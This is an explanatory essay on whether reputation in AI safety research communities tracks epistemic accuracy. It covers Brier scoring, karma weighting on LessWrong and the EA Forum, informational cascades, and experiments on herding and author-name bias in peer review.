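# Does status in AI safety research communities track epistemic accuracy?

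## What status and accuracy mean, and how they can be compared

On a simple definition, AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition fits poorly with how people in the field talk about their work. Much of that talk is about the worry that very capable future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

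*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. In a community this small, people know one another by reputation, and reputation influences whose essays people read, who gets grants, and whose predictions about the next decade newcomers adopt. Whether reputation goes to the people who turn out to be right is an empirical question, but it is difficult to answer because both reputation and accuracy are hard to measure.

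### The community and its institutions

AI safety researchers do much of their publishing and arguing outside academic journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, gives the usual reason in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*: even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI adds that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference opens. So ordinary academic markers of status count for less in AI safety than in most sciences, and other markers have taken their place.

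The three web forums that matter most are LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on AI risk drew many of today's researchers into the field, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about reasoning. It has since become a gathering place for people working on alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values). The LessWrong team launched the more selective AI Alignment Forum in 2018. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, only 50 to 100 people could post there without review in 2021. Several existing members had to be excited about an applicant's work before the applicant could join, and a job in alignment was not enough. The EA Forum, started in 2014, serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports it, according to the EA Forum's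 *Effective Altruism Forum*. Readers on all three sites vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma.

Most AI safety funding comes from a handful of donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder and draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, whose figures are often best guesses, puts Longview Philanthropy next at $60 million for 2025. It also covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. This money reaches projects through very few people. *AI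 safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists with tens of billions of dollars to place, most of it waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so it matters whom those two people trust.

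The community is also unusually fond of forecasting. Metaculus publishes precisely worded questions about future events, collects probabilities from thousands of users and scores them once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, under the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studies how well people and AI systems forecast. Forecasting is one of four practices that *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies as holding the community together, along with its forums and career advice, its research papers and its prize competitions. People can also get noticed through any of these practices.

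### Status, and being right

Status here means a person's standing in a community, as shown by how much others read, cite and fund their work and defer to it. Prominence, or how widely a person's name is known, is one part of status. Studies often use it because it is the easiest part to count, but it can differ from overall status. A commentator with half a million followers may have no influence on researchers, while a grant adviser unknown outside the field can change the direction of a subfield.

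Deference means adopting a belief because a particular person or group holds it. Deference is reasonable because nobody has time to check every argument about AI, and a newcomer who copies a reliable expert will do better than one who reasons badly alone. But the newcomer also copies the expert's mistakes, and copying makes agreement hard to interpret. Fifty people who expect a catastrophe provide roughly one person's worth of evidence if forty-nine of them are trusting the fiftieth, and much more if each of them worked through the arguments. Transformer warns that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth" in AI safety, where funders and researchers often share offices, friends and homes.

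Epistemic accuracy is how closely a person's stated beliefs match what turns out to be true. The word "stated" matters, since nobody can score a belief that its holder kept private or left vague. Accuracy is also only one of several things a community might reasonably admire:

- *Usefulness.* A forecaster who gives the local average chance of rain every morning will be right about the averages and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.
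- *Originality.* The first person to describe a way in which AI systems might fail has done something valuable even if they badly overrate its likelihood. Someone who repeats the consensus may have an excellent record and nothing new to offer.
- *Persuasiveness.* This is the one most easily mistaken for accuracy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls what set Tetlock off in the 1980s: highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. They could not all be right, and their credentials did not help in telling who was. Tetlock's answer was to collect predictions that events could confirm or refute, and then wait.

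A weak link between status and accuracy would show that deferring to high-status people on questions of fact is less reliable than it seems. The community might still be honouring the right people, but for new ideas rather than accuracy.

### Putting a number on accuracy

Beliefs can be scored once people attach probabilities to them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Early weather forecasters were often poorly calibrated. In a series of 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

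That series comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the paper that introduced what is now the standard measure. For each event, take the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap between them, then average over all *n* events:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. Zero means certainty about everything and no mistakes; 1 means certainty about everything and nothing but mistakes. (The 1950 version also adds the squared gap for the event not happening, so its figures for yes-or-no questions come out twice as large.)

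Suppose three people each forecast the same ten events, seven of which then happen, and each person gives the same probability every time.

| Forecast for every event | Penalty for each of the 7 that happened | Penalty for each of the 3 that did not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 90% sounds knowledgeable, and in conversation would probably come across as the best of the three. They lean the right way on seven events out of ten, but their three confident misses cancel out what their confidence gained on the other seven, so they score no better than the forecaster who says 50%. The forecaster who says 70% is more accurate than both, though less interesting to listen to.

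Bold forecasts can improve a person's score if they know where to be bold. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes how to split the score into calibration error, minus resolution (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't), plus a term that depends only on how common the events are. In the example, that last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everyone. Everyone's resolution is zero, because each person gives the same forecast for all ten events. The 90% and 50% forecasters are both 20 percentage points away from the true rate of 70%, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to each of their scores. Suppose a fourth person says 90% for five of the events, all of which happen, and 40% for the other five, of which two happen. This person scores 0.125, which is far better than the others.

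Forecasters who claim more confidence than they have get a worse Brier score on average. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. If a forecaster believes 80% and says 90%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.01, the square of the exaggeration. Metaculus uses a different proper score, on which higher is better. For the same case, its *Scores FAQ* gives an expected score of 28 for saying 80% and about 22 for saying 90%. Someone who writes for votes or followers faces no such penalty, which is one reason to suspect that status and accuracy might diverge.

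A Brier score depends heavily on which events a person forecasts, as Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*. Someone who knows the exact odds of a coin toss will average 0.25, while someone who knows the exact odds of events with a 10% chance will average 0.09, though neither is the better forecaster. Two writers' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions, and well-known writers almost never have. Even if each event in the example really had a 90% chance, seven or fewer of the ten would happen by luck about 7% of the time, so ten predictions are too few to show that someone is overconfident. As an example of a realistic score, *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record* gives 0.207 for the site's combined forecast on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33.

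### Claims that have not resolved

Accuracy can be measured only if someone can eventually look up the answer. Metaculus requires this of its questions, and gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad one, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a collapse had happened. Many central claims about AI risk have the same problem. For example, "Advanced AI will tend to pursue goals its makers did not intend" has no date and no test that both sides have agreed to accept.

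Other claims are clear enough but conditional, such as the claim that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. If the warning persuades companies not to build it, nobody learns whether the claim was true. Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition fails, so forecasters neither gain nor lose points. If companies do build it and the claim is correct, nobody will survive to score the forecasts.

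Some of the disagreement is about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and evidence on that question is coming in. Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking writes that people who took short timelines to powerful AI seriously "are looking increasingly correct". That is a fair reading of recent progress, but it is an interim judgement and does not settle how dangerous powerful AI will be.

To compare status with accuracy, researchers therefore have to use substitutes for the truth. The list below orders the main ones from closest to the truth to furthest from it.

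1. *Short-term forecasts.* The forecaster commits to a number in advance and events settle the matter. The weakness is one of transfer, since skill at predicting next year's AI benchmarks may not carry over to predicting what superintelligence would do.
2. *Working code.* An answer to a programming question runs or it fails, whoever wrote it. It may still break on cases nobody tried, and the measure gets weaker if a study counts an answer as correct merely because the person who asked accepted it.
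3. *Replication.* A second team repeats an experiment and checks whether the result appears again. This tests the claim itself, but noisily: a small replication can miss a real effect, and a faithful copy of a flawed design can reproduce the flaw.
4. *Later votes.* A year or more on, readers vote on which posts proved most valuable. They know more than the first voters did, but what they are giving is still an opinion. Many of them are the same people, and they may remember which posts were popular.

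Later votes are the weakest substitute, but they bear most directly on AI safety writing because they are cast on the same posts that earned the writers their standing. Working code has nothing to do with AI risk. Short-term forecasts about AI are probably the best compromise, as they are on roughly the right subject and can be checked against what happens.

### Reading a correlation

Studies that compare status with one of these substitutes often report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Zero means that status and accuracy have no straight-line relationship that would help in guessing one from the other, and 1 means that they rise together exactly along a straight line. Values in between are harder to picture, so suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.4 between status and accuracy, and that both follow a bell curve.

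If the correlation between status and accuracy is 0.4, then the higher-status person in a randomly chosen pair will also be the more accurate one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone in roughly the top 2% for status will on average be more accurate than about 79% of the community, which is well short of what their reputation suggests. The 0.4 is not the share of the time that high-status people are right. Squaring it gives 0.16, which means that 16% of the variation in accuracy is associated with status and 84% is not. Status is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and a reader with nothing better to go on should give it some weight. A reader who can check the argument, or the person's past predictions, should trust what they find over the person's status.

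The correlation also does not explain why status and accuracy go together. Accurate people may earn status, or status may make people more accurate by giving them better information and cleverer colleagues. With only thirty people in the study, the plausible range for the true correlation would be about 0.05 to 0.66, from almost no relationship to a strong one.

The choice of proxy can raise or lower the measured correlation between status and accuracy. A noisy measure of accuracy lowers it, so a real link can look weak. Studying only popular posts usually lowers it too, because the unpopular posts that would have provided contrast are missing. Using later votes to measure accuracy can raise it, because if voters partly remember which posts did well the first time, the study is partly comparing popularity with itself. Even a high correlation does not reveal errors that everyone shares. For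 example, the most respected people in a field could be the least wrong about when some capability will arrive and still be wrong by ten years.

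## How votes become karma on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

On all three forums, each user has a karma score, which is the sum of the votes on everything they have posted. The EA Forum took its voting system from LessWrong, so the two sites have mostly the same rules. The Alignment Forum adds a second score.

### Casting a vote

Anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A reader may want more of something because it is funny, brave or wrong in an instructive way, so even a conscientious vote doesn't necessarily reflect whether the reader thinks the writer is right. The EA Forum's guidelines ask people not to strong-upvote a comment merely because they agree with it, and not to upvote because they like the author. Nobody can really enforce this, because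 votes are anonymous and administrators look up who cast them only when they suspect abuse such as mass downvoting.

One click casts a normal vote. Holding the button down, or double-tapping on a phone, casts a strong vote, whose weight depends on the voter's karma. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, last updated in April 2024, includes these steps, and its table is identical to the one in the EA Forum's *Vote strength*.

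| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A new user's vote is worth 1 point, whether normal or strong. A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma is worth 10, so that user's strong downvote cancels upvotes from ten new users. The largest strong vote is worth 16. Users who once looked up Yudkowsky's strong vote found that it was worth 13.

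Under these rules, a comment can get a negative score even if most voters upvote it. In an example from a debate on the EA Forum, nine established users give a comment normal upvotes worth 2 each, and three others strongly downvote it with votes worth 9, 8 and 7. Three quarters of the voters upvote the comment, but its score is 18 − 24 = −6, and the site collapses comments at −5.

Nearly all of this inequality comes from strong votes, because a normal vote is never worth more than 2. A veteran who casts only normal votes has less effect than someone with 100 karma who always casts strong ones. Several users whose strong votes are worth about 10 say they hardly ever cast them, since 10 points would swamp a typical comment's score. Others use them more freely, and a user whose strong vote is worth 7 can create a 14-point gap between two comments by strongly upvoting one and strongly downvoting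 the other. Scores therefore depend partly on how readily people cast strong votes, which has no obvious connection with who is right.

### Adding the votes up

A user's karma is a running total, so it grows with output. *Revisiting the karma system* (Arepo, 2022), a critique by a pseudonymous EA Forum user, started a discussion in which Michael St. Jules put his high ranking down mainly to a large number of comments that got one or two ordinary upvotes each. He had written the fifth-most comments of any user on the forum. St. Jules suggested also counting a user's average karma per vote, but another user, Charles He, objected that people would then aim for zingers.

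Karma totals also drift upwards over time, so comparing the raw karma of a writer from 2015 with that of one from 2025 partly measures when they wrote. As a forum grows, it has more voters, and their votes count for more as they gain karma. Every vote on the EA Forum was worth one point before its relaunch in late 2018, and the site never reweighted those old votes. The forum now offers a ranking that divides a post's karma by the average for its month, though recent posts still took most of the top places when users tried it in 2022.

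### Reaching the front page

Votes also decide what people see. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives the formula that LessWrong borrowed from the technology site Hacker News to rank recent posts:

score = karma / (age + *b*)^*a*

The constants *a* and *b* control how fast a post sinks. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 2 hours and *a* is 1.5. A four-hour-old post with 20 karma then scores 20 / 6^1.5, or about 1.36, and a day-old post needs about 180 karma to match it. Early votes therefore raise a post's score much more than late ones, even if the visible karma doesn't sway later voters. If a post has 5 karma after its first hour and a veteran adds a strong vote worth 10, its score triples and takes more than three hours to fall back to its earlier value.

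On the EA Forum, a post's starting score also depends on its author's karma. Each new post starts with its author's own strong upvote, so a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts at 10 and a newcomer's starts at 1. Even if the newcomer's argument is better, the post needs nine more points from other users to match that starting score.

This ranking favours posts that readers can appreciate quickly. If an argument takes two evenings to check, the most careful readers will vote after it has left the page. The sites also adjust the ranking by subject. LessWrong gives a default boost to posts about rationality and about how the world works, which the team added when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else. In 2022 the EA Forum took 25 points off posts about the effective altruism community to keep gossip from dominating.

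LessWrong later made a mixed list the default for logged-in users, with half the posts chosen by the formula and half by a commercial recommendation engine that learns from what people click, read and vote on. In the first tests, users who got the engine's choices clicked 20–30% more often than a control group, but the developers found that this was because the engine served the most clickbait-like titles. Votes did not help correct this, because people seemed to vote on clickbait at least as readily as on newer posts, though this was a developer's impression and the post gives no figures for it. The team then required half the recommendations to be more than a year old and at most a fifth to be less than a month old.

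The same developer noticed that people vote much less on old posts, which limits how well karma can track accuracy. If somebody predicts in 2024 what AI systems will do in 2026 and turns out to be right, most of the votes on that prediction date from the week it appeared, before anyone could check it.

A few LessWrong moderators also choose posts to feature, using their own judgement rather than votes. Each week they pick up to about three and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025.

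### What karma gives its owner

Karma brings privileges as well as heavier votes. Under LessWrong's rules as of January 2025, users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. Users at −1 or below could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. The site imposed stricter limits on people with persistently negative scores, but only if several users had downvoted them. The EA Forum has adopted the same system. LessWrong users with 50 karma can moderate the discussion under their personal posts, and those with 2,000 can also do so on their front-page posts, which gives well-regarded writers some control over criticism beneath their work.

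The limits are mainly meant to reduce spam and rambling, and in the team's experience most heavily downvoted newcomers are rude, unclear or repeating old arguments. Still, the safe way to avoid the limits is not to annoy people. One user pointed out that someone under a limit could get it lifted sooner by posting harmless comments as often as the rules allowed.

The greater worry is that votes give users karma, which makes their own votes stronger. Suppose 60 users hold one view about AI risk and 40 hold another. They all write at the same rate and give a normal upvote to every comment from their own side.

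- *At the start,* each majority comment earns 60 points and each minority comment earns 40.
- *After 17 comments each,* the majority's members pass 1,000 karma and their votes double. Their comments now earn 120 points, against 40 for the minority.
- *After 25 comments each,* the minority's members reach 1,000 karma too. The scores settle at 120 against 80, which is the original ratio.

Karma does feed back into voting power, but the table limits the effect. With strong votes, a similar gap opens at every step, though each time by a smaller proportion. If voting power rose in direct proportion to karma, the gap would widen indefinitely. Even with the limit, the majority in the example gains extra dominance for a while only because it is larger, and this would happen whichever side was right.

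### The Alignment Forum's second score

Only the Alignment Forum's small, hand-picked membership can vote there. Everything posted there also appears automatically on LessWrong. A member's vote on one of these posts counts towards both the ordinary LessWrong score and a separate Alignment Forum score, marked with the Greek letter omega. Votes from everyone else change only the ordinary score.

The omega score is therefore closer to peer review than to a vote open to all readers. It excludes votes from people who arrived because a post went viral, and members are better placed than most readers to spot a technical mistake. But people become members by impressing existing members, and someone who thinks the group's whole approach to alignment is misguided would have trouble finding several members who are excited about their work. A high omega score could therefore mean that a post is sound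 or that it fits the members' research tastes. Because there are so few voters, a handful of strong votes can also determine the score.

### The agreement vote

When a comment can receive only one kind of vote, an upvote can mean either that the comment is good or that the reader agrees with it. The LessWrong team experimented with other kinds of vote in *Open Thread—Jan 2022 [Vote Experiment!]* (2022), and on 24 June 2022 it added a second vote to all new comment threads. Readers now mark separately whether they want to see more comments like this one and whether they agree with it. Agreement votes don't affect the writer's karma or the order of comments. The EA Forum followed about two months later. The hope was that people would upvote good comments they disagreed with, and that dissenters could tell whether their comments were unwelcome or most voters just disagreed with them.

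Agreement is a poor proxy for truth, as some users pointed out when agreement voting launched. One wanted buttons for true and false, and feared that the new vote would mostly measure how much he differed from other readers. Agreement votes are also weighted like other votes, so a single vote put one comment in the launch discussion at −10. Agreement voting covered only comments. Writers build their reputations through posts, but each post still got one score that mixed quality, agreement and liking for the author.

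Karma and agreement scores still move together. An EA Forum user who plotted them for comments from 2022 found a strong relationship, although he reported no coefficient. Readers offered three explanations. The first is that voters may overrate comments they agree with. The second is that true comments may tend to be both useful and widely believed, in which case the correlation isn't a problem. The third is that comments with more readers get more votes of both kinds. Suppose ten people vote on a comment in a quiet thread and a hundred vote on one in a busy thread, and in both cases 80% upvote and 60% agree. If every vote is worth one point, the quiet comment scores +6 for karma and +2 for agreement, while the busy one scores +60 and +20. Both totals rise even though the voters split the same way. The percentages of voters who upvoted and who agreed would be much more informative than the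 totals.

Another reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement that year mostly defended the leaders of effective altruism, or their decisions, against criticism. Those defences may have been correct, but people also press "agree" to show loyalty, and the score doesn't show which votes were cast for that reason.

### The dispute over weighted votes

Critics of weighted voting have made much the same case for years. Arepo argued that people with a lot of karma are mostly the most active users, who are also the most likely to have absorbed the group's beliefs, so giving them heavier votes amplifies a bias that would exist anyway. Arepo had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts at the time and already had a strong vote worth 5, which rose to 6 after users upvoted the complaint. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, put the question to EA Forum users again and added the worry that people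 whose dissent is hidden by downvotes may stop writing. If so, any poll of current users will make the system look better than it is, because it will miss the people the system drove away.

St. Jules raised the more specific problem that one established user can strongly downvote a new post and knock it off the front page before others have seen it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this rarely matters there because many of the most active voters browse a list of all posts, and a negative score tends to attract more attention than a low positive one. His evidence is about LessWrong's most active users, though, and Arepo and St. Jules both said they rarely looked past the EA Forum's front page.

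The LessWrong team defends weighted votes mainly by arguing that equal votes would give control to whoever arrives when a topic becomes popular. On Reddit, where every vote counts the same, the top posts in a specialist group are often ones that reached a mass audience and have little to do with the group's subject. In April 2023, Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and other AI news brought a similar wave of newcomers to LessWrong. Weighting votes also makes fake accounts less worthwhile.

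This is a good argument for giving newcomers less say, but a much weaker one for the vote weights in the upper half of the table. An early critic on the EA Forum asked what a weight of sixteen would achieve that a weight of two or four would not. Reducing the weight of a user with 100,000 karma from 13 to 6 would give no more power to a stranger who arrives with a news story. The case for the higher weights depends on karma continuing to indicate better judgement as it rises.

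Stefan Schubert, replying to Arepo, wanted the differences to be larger because he found the opinions of the best-informed users more useful, though he agreed that the system rewards quantity too much. Guy Raveh answered that long activity on a forum may show that someone knows what other users think, but is a bad guide to how much they know about reality. This was their main disagreement, and neither had data.

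There is also little evidence for the charge of groupthink. Charles He complained that critics rarely name a belief that the voting system has sustained. Arepo gave an example, estimating that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists think the orthogonality thesis (the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal) shows that AI is extremely likely to wipe out humanity. The thesis doesn't show this by itself, because it is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. But the estimate was a guess, and people could have picked up the mistake from books or friends rather than through karma.

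Users have suggested many fixes, such as a monthly allowance of strong votes, or a rule that no more than half of the upvotes on a comment can count as strong. LessWrong's developers have also considered EigenKarma, in which a vote counts for more if trusted users trust the voter. The EA Forum user Linch proposed a more basic test: rank the same posts by weighted and by unweighted karma and see which ranking is better. Linch noted that it is difficult to find a "ground truth" to judge the rankings against.

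## How early votes and well-known names change later judgements

A reader on LessWrong or the EA Forum usually sees a post's karma and its author's name before deciding how to vote. Both could be useful, since earlier voters may have noticed something and an author with a good record probably deserves a closer look. But if readers herd, meaning that they partly copy the judgements they can see, a post's high score is weaker evidence of its quality than it looks.

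### How a cascade starts

Herding can go wrong even when everybody reasons perfectly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagine people choosing in turn between two options. Each person has a private signal, an impression that is more likely to be right than wrong. They can also see what everyone before them chose, but not why. An informational cascade begins when it is sensible for the next person to ignore their own impression and follow the others.

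Suppose readers vote in turn on whether an argument is sound. The argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and each reader's own impression is right two times in three.

1. The first voter has nothing else to go on and votes according to their own impression.
2. The second voter can work out the first voter's impression from the vote. If the second voter's impression is the same, they vote the same way. If it is different, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we can assume they go with their own impression.
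3. If the first two votes agree, the third voter copies them whatever their own impression, because two impressions outweigh one. If the first two votes cancel out, the third voter is in the same position as the first.

The third voter would have copied regardless of their own opinion, so the fourth learns nothing from the third vote. The fourth voter therefore faces the same choice as the third and copies too, as does everyone after that.

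The first two voters are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. After a split the process starts again. Right cascades are therefore four times as common as wrong ones, which means that one cascade in five is wrong. A cascade has begun by the tenth vote about 98% of the time, and later votes then add nothing, however many there are. If the same people voted without seeing one another's votes, each extra voter would help:

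| Number of voters | Majority is wrong if votes are hidden | Majority is wrong if votes are visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 21% | 23% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% |
| 101 | 0.03% | 20% |

(In the 1992 paper, a voter facing evenly balanced evidence tosses a coin instead. That makes things worse, with two cascades in seven going wrong.)

In this example, someone who joins a cascade is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone who trusts their own impression. Copying is therefore the better choice for each voter, not a sign of laziness or conformity. But it leaves people who come later worse off, because they never find out what the copiers privately thought, and a post's hundred upvotes could reflect the impressions of only two people.

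A respected voter can make a group's judgement less accurate by voting first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) considers a "fashion leader" whose signal is known to be slightly better than everyone else's. Suppose she votes first and is right 70% of the time. Every later voter defers to her, even when their own impression differs, so the group is right 70% of the time instead of 80%. If she voted last, her vote could not influence the others. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, had its judges vote in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still do something similar.

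Cascades are also easy to break because they rest on little evidence. In the example, one public piece of evidence as good as a single reader's impression is enough to make the next doubter vote according to their doubts. A critical comment could provide that evidence. Unlike votes, comments can also pass on reasons. If each voter could see earlier voters' impressions rather than just their votes, the group would eventually settle on the right answer. Stating probabilities helps too, because someone who moves from 80% to 70% after reading a post reveals a doubt that an upvote would hide.

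Forum voting differs from the model because most readers can skip voting, they see the total but not the order of the votes, and they may upvote a post because they enjoyed it. So the one-in-five figure shouldn't be applied to karma. In the model, many agreeing votes can be weak evidence, but measuring how much people actually copy requires experiments.

### Planted votes and visible counts

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes the closest experiment to forum karma. It ran for five months on a news site where users voted comments up or down, much as on Reddit. The researchers gave a random selection of the 101,281 comments an upvote or a downvote at the start and left others alone for comparison.

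A planted upvote made a further upvote 32% more likely. That is a relative increase, so if ten in a hundred readers would have upvoted a comment anyway, about thirteen would do so after the planted vote. The effect accumulated, raising final ratings by 25% on average. The researchers chose the comments at random, so the difference came from the planted vote and what followed it, not from the quality of the comments.

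Planted downvotes did not have the opposite effect, because other users voted to correct them. This fits Habryka's remark that negative scores attract attention on LessWrong. The result also suggests that unearned praise lasts longer than unearned criticism, at least where people can still see the criticised comment. Herding varied by topic and by whether readers saw the opinions of friends or enemies.

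*Meta*, a post on LessWrong, applied the finding to the forum's own karma. The comparison is reasonable but inexact. A LessWrong post starts with its author's own vote, which can count for far more than one point, but regular users know this and may discount it. The experiment also doesn't show whether readers should ignore votes in general. Unlike a planted vote, which is worthless as evidence, most real votes come from somebody who has at least glanced at the comment.

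Muchnik and colleagues measured the effect of one vote on one comment. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied how copying affects a whole ranking by repeating the same process in separate groups. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

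In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs became popular also differed between worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could have almost any level of success. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads in a second experiment, instead of arranging them randomly in a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

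The second layout is much more like a forum's front page. If posts behave like songs, a very popular post is unlikely to be terrible, but hardly anybody may have read several others that are equally good. The popular posts' writers will then have reputations that partly reflect luck. A community's members will find this hard to notice, because they see only their own community's history, and its favourites will look like obvious choices afterwards.

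Unlike a song, a post about AI risk can be factually wrong. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland, and paid them for accuracy. Each student answered every question five times. Depending on the condition, students saw the others' answers, the average, or nothing between rounds.

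When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The students also became more confident. After the answers converged, the truth often lay near the edge of their range or outside it, so an observer who took the narrow range as a sign of knowledge would have been misled. The same could happen when AI researchers compare their predictions.

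### The same paper under different names

Names are harder to study than votes, because well-known people may write better things. One solution is to keep the text the same and change the name. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*. They used a real finance paper written by two members of their team, Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42.

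The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. Nobody could look the paper up, because the authors had not posted or presented it anywhere. The 313 reviewers in these groups made the following recommendations:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
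|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

These differences are very large for an identical manuscript. In other groups, the invitation itself named the author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. The people who agreed to review Inoua's paper reviewed it somewhat more favourably than people who learned his name later. This selection effect was large enough that Inoua's disadvantage compared with a fully anonymous process was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained.

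This experiment's weakness is that it used one paper and an extreme pair of authors. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covered 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference. Most had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names (single-blind review) and two who could not (double-blind review). The study counted an author as famous if they had published at least 100 papers, including at least three at earlier meetings of the same conference.

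Having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable single-blind review by 1.63, after allowing for the scores from the double-blind reviewers. This would raise a 25% chance of a favourable review to about 35%. The odds were multiplied by 1.58 for an author at a top university and by 2.10 for one at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook.

These figures may overstate the bias. The analysis measured a paper's quality only by its double-blind scores, and two double-blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely (correlation 0.38). If famous authors' papers were better in ways that the double-blind reviewers missed and the single-blind reviewers noticed, the analysis would count the difference as bias. The conference also assigned papers partly by reviewers' requests, and single-blind reviewers could base their requests on authors' names. *The role of author identities in peer review*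 cites published criticism of the design.

More recent experiments mostly find an advantage for established people, though rarely one as large as Smith's. In *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations*, Uchida (2025) randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see or not see the authors' names on 657 submitted papers. Two reviewers who saw the names and two who didn't assessed each paper. Hiding the names helped early-career applicants and people from outside the top 20 institutions. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists to rate abstracts and found that changing the author's country or university made little difference. That study didn't use famous individuals, though, and a good university is a much weaker sign of status than a Nobel prize.

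Language models are also influenced by prestige when they review papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) gave models identical papers with randomly chosen author identities, and the models were significantly more likely to reject papers attributed to less prestigious institutions.

### When a name is good evidence

One could reply that reviewers are right to take notice of names. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* argues that people presumably become well known by doing exceptionally good research. By that argument, they should do just as well when their names are hidden, and a drop would suggest bias.

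This test is too simple, because a careful reader can learn something from an author's name that isn't in the paper. Suppose that half of the papers by well-known authors hold up, but only a fifth of those by unknown authors do. A reviewer reads one paper of each kind and forms a favourable impression of both. Such impressions are right two times in three. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the well-known author's paper now has a 67% chance of holding up and the unknown author's has a 33% chance. It would be a mistake to treat them identically. The gap in Huber and colleagues' experiment may therefore be partly sound inference.

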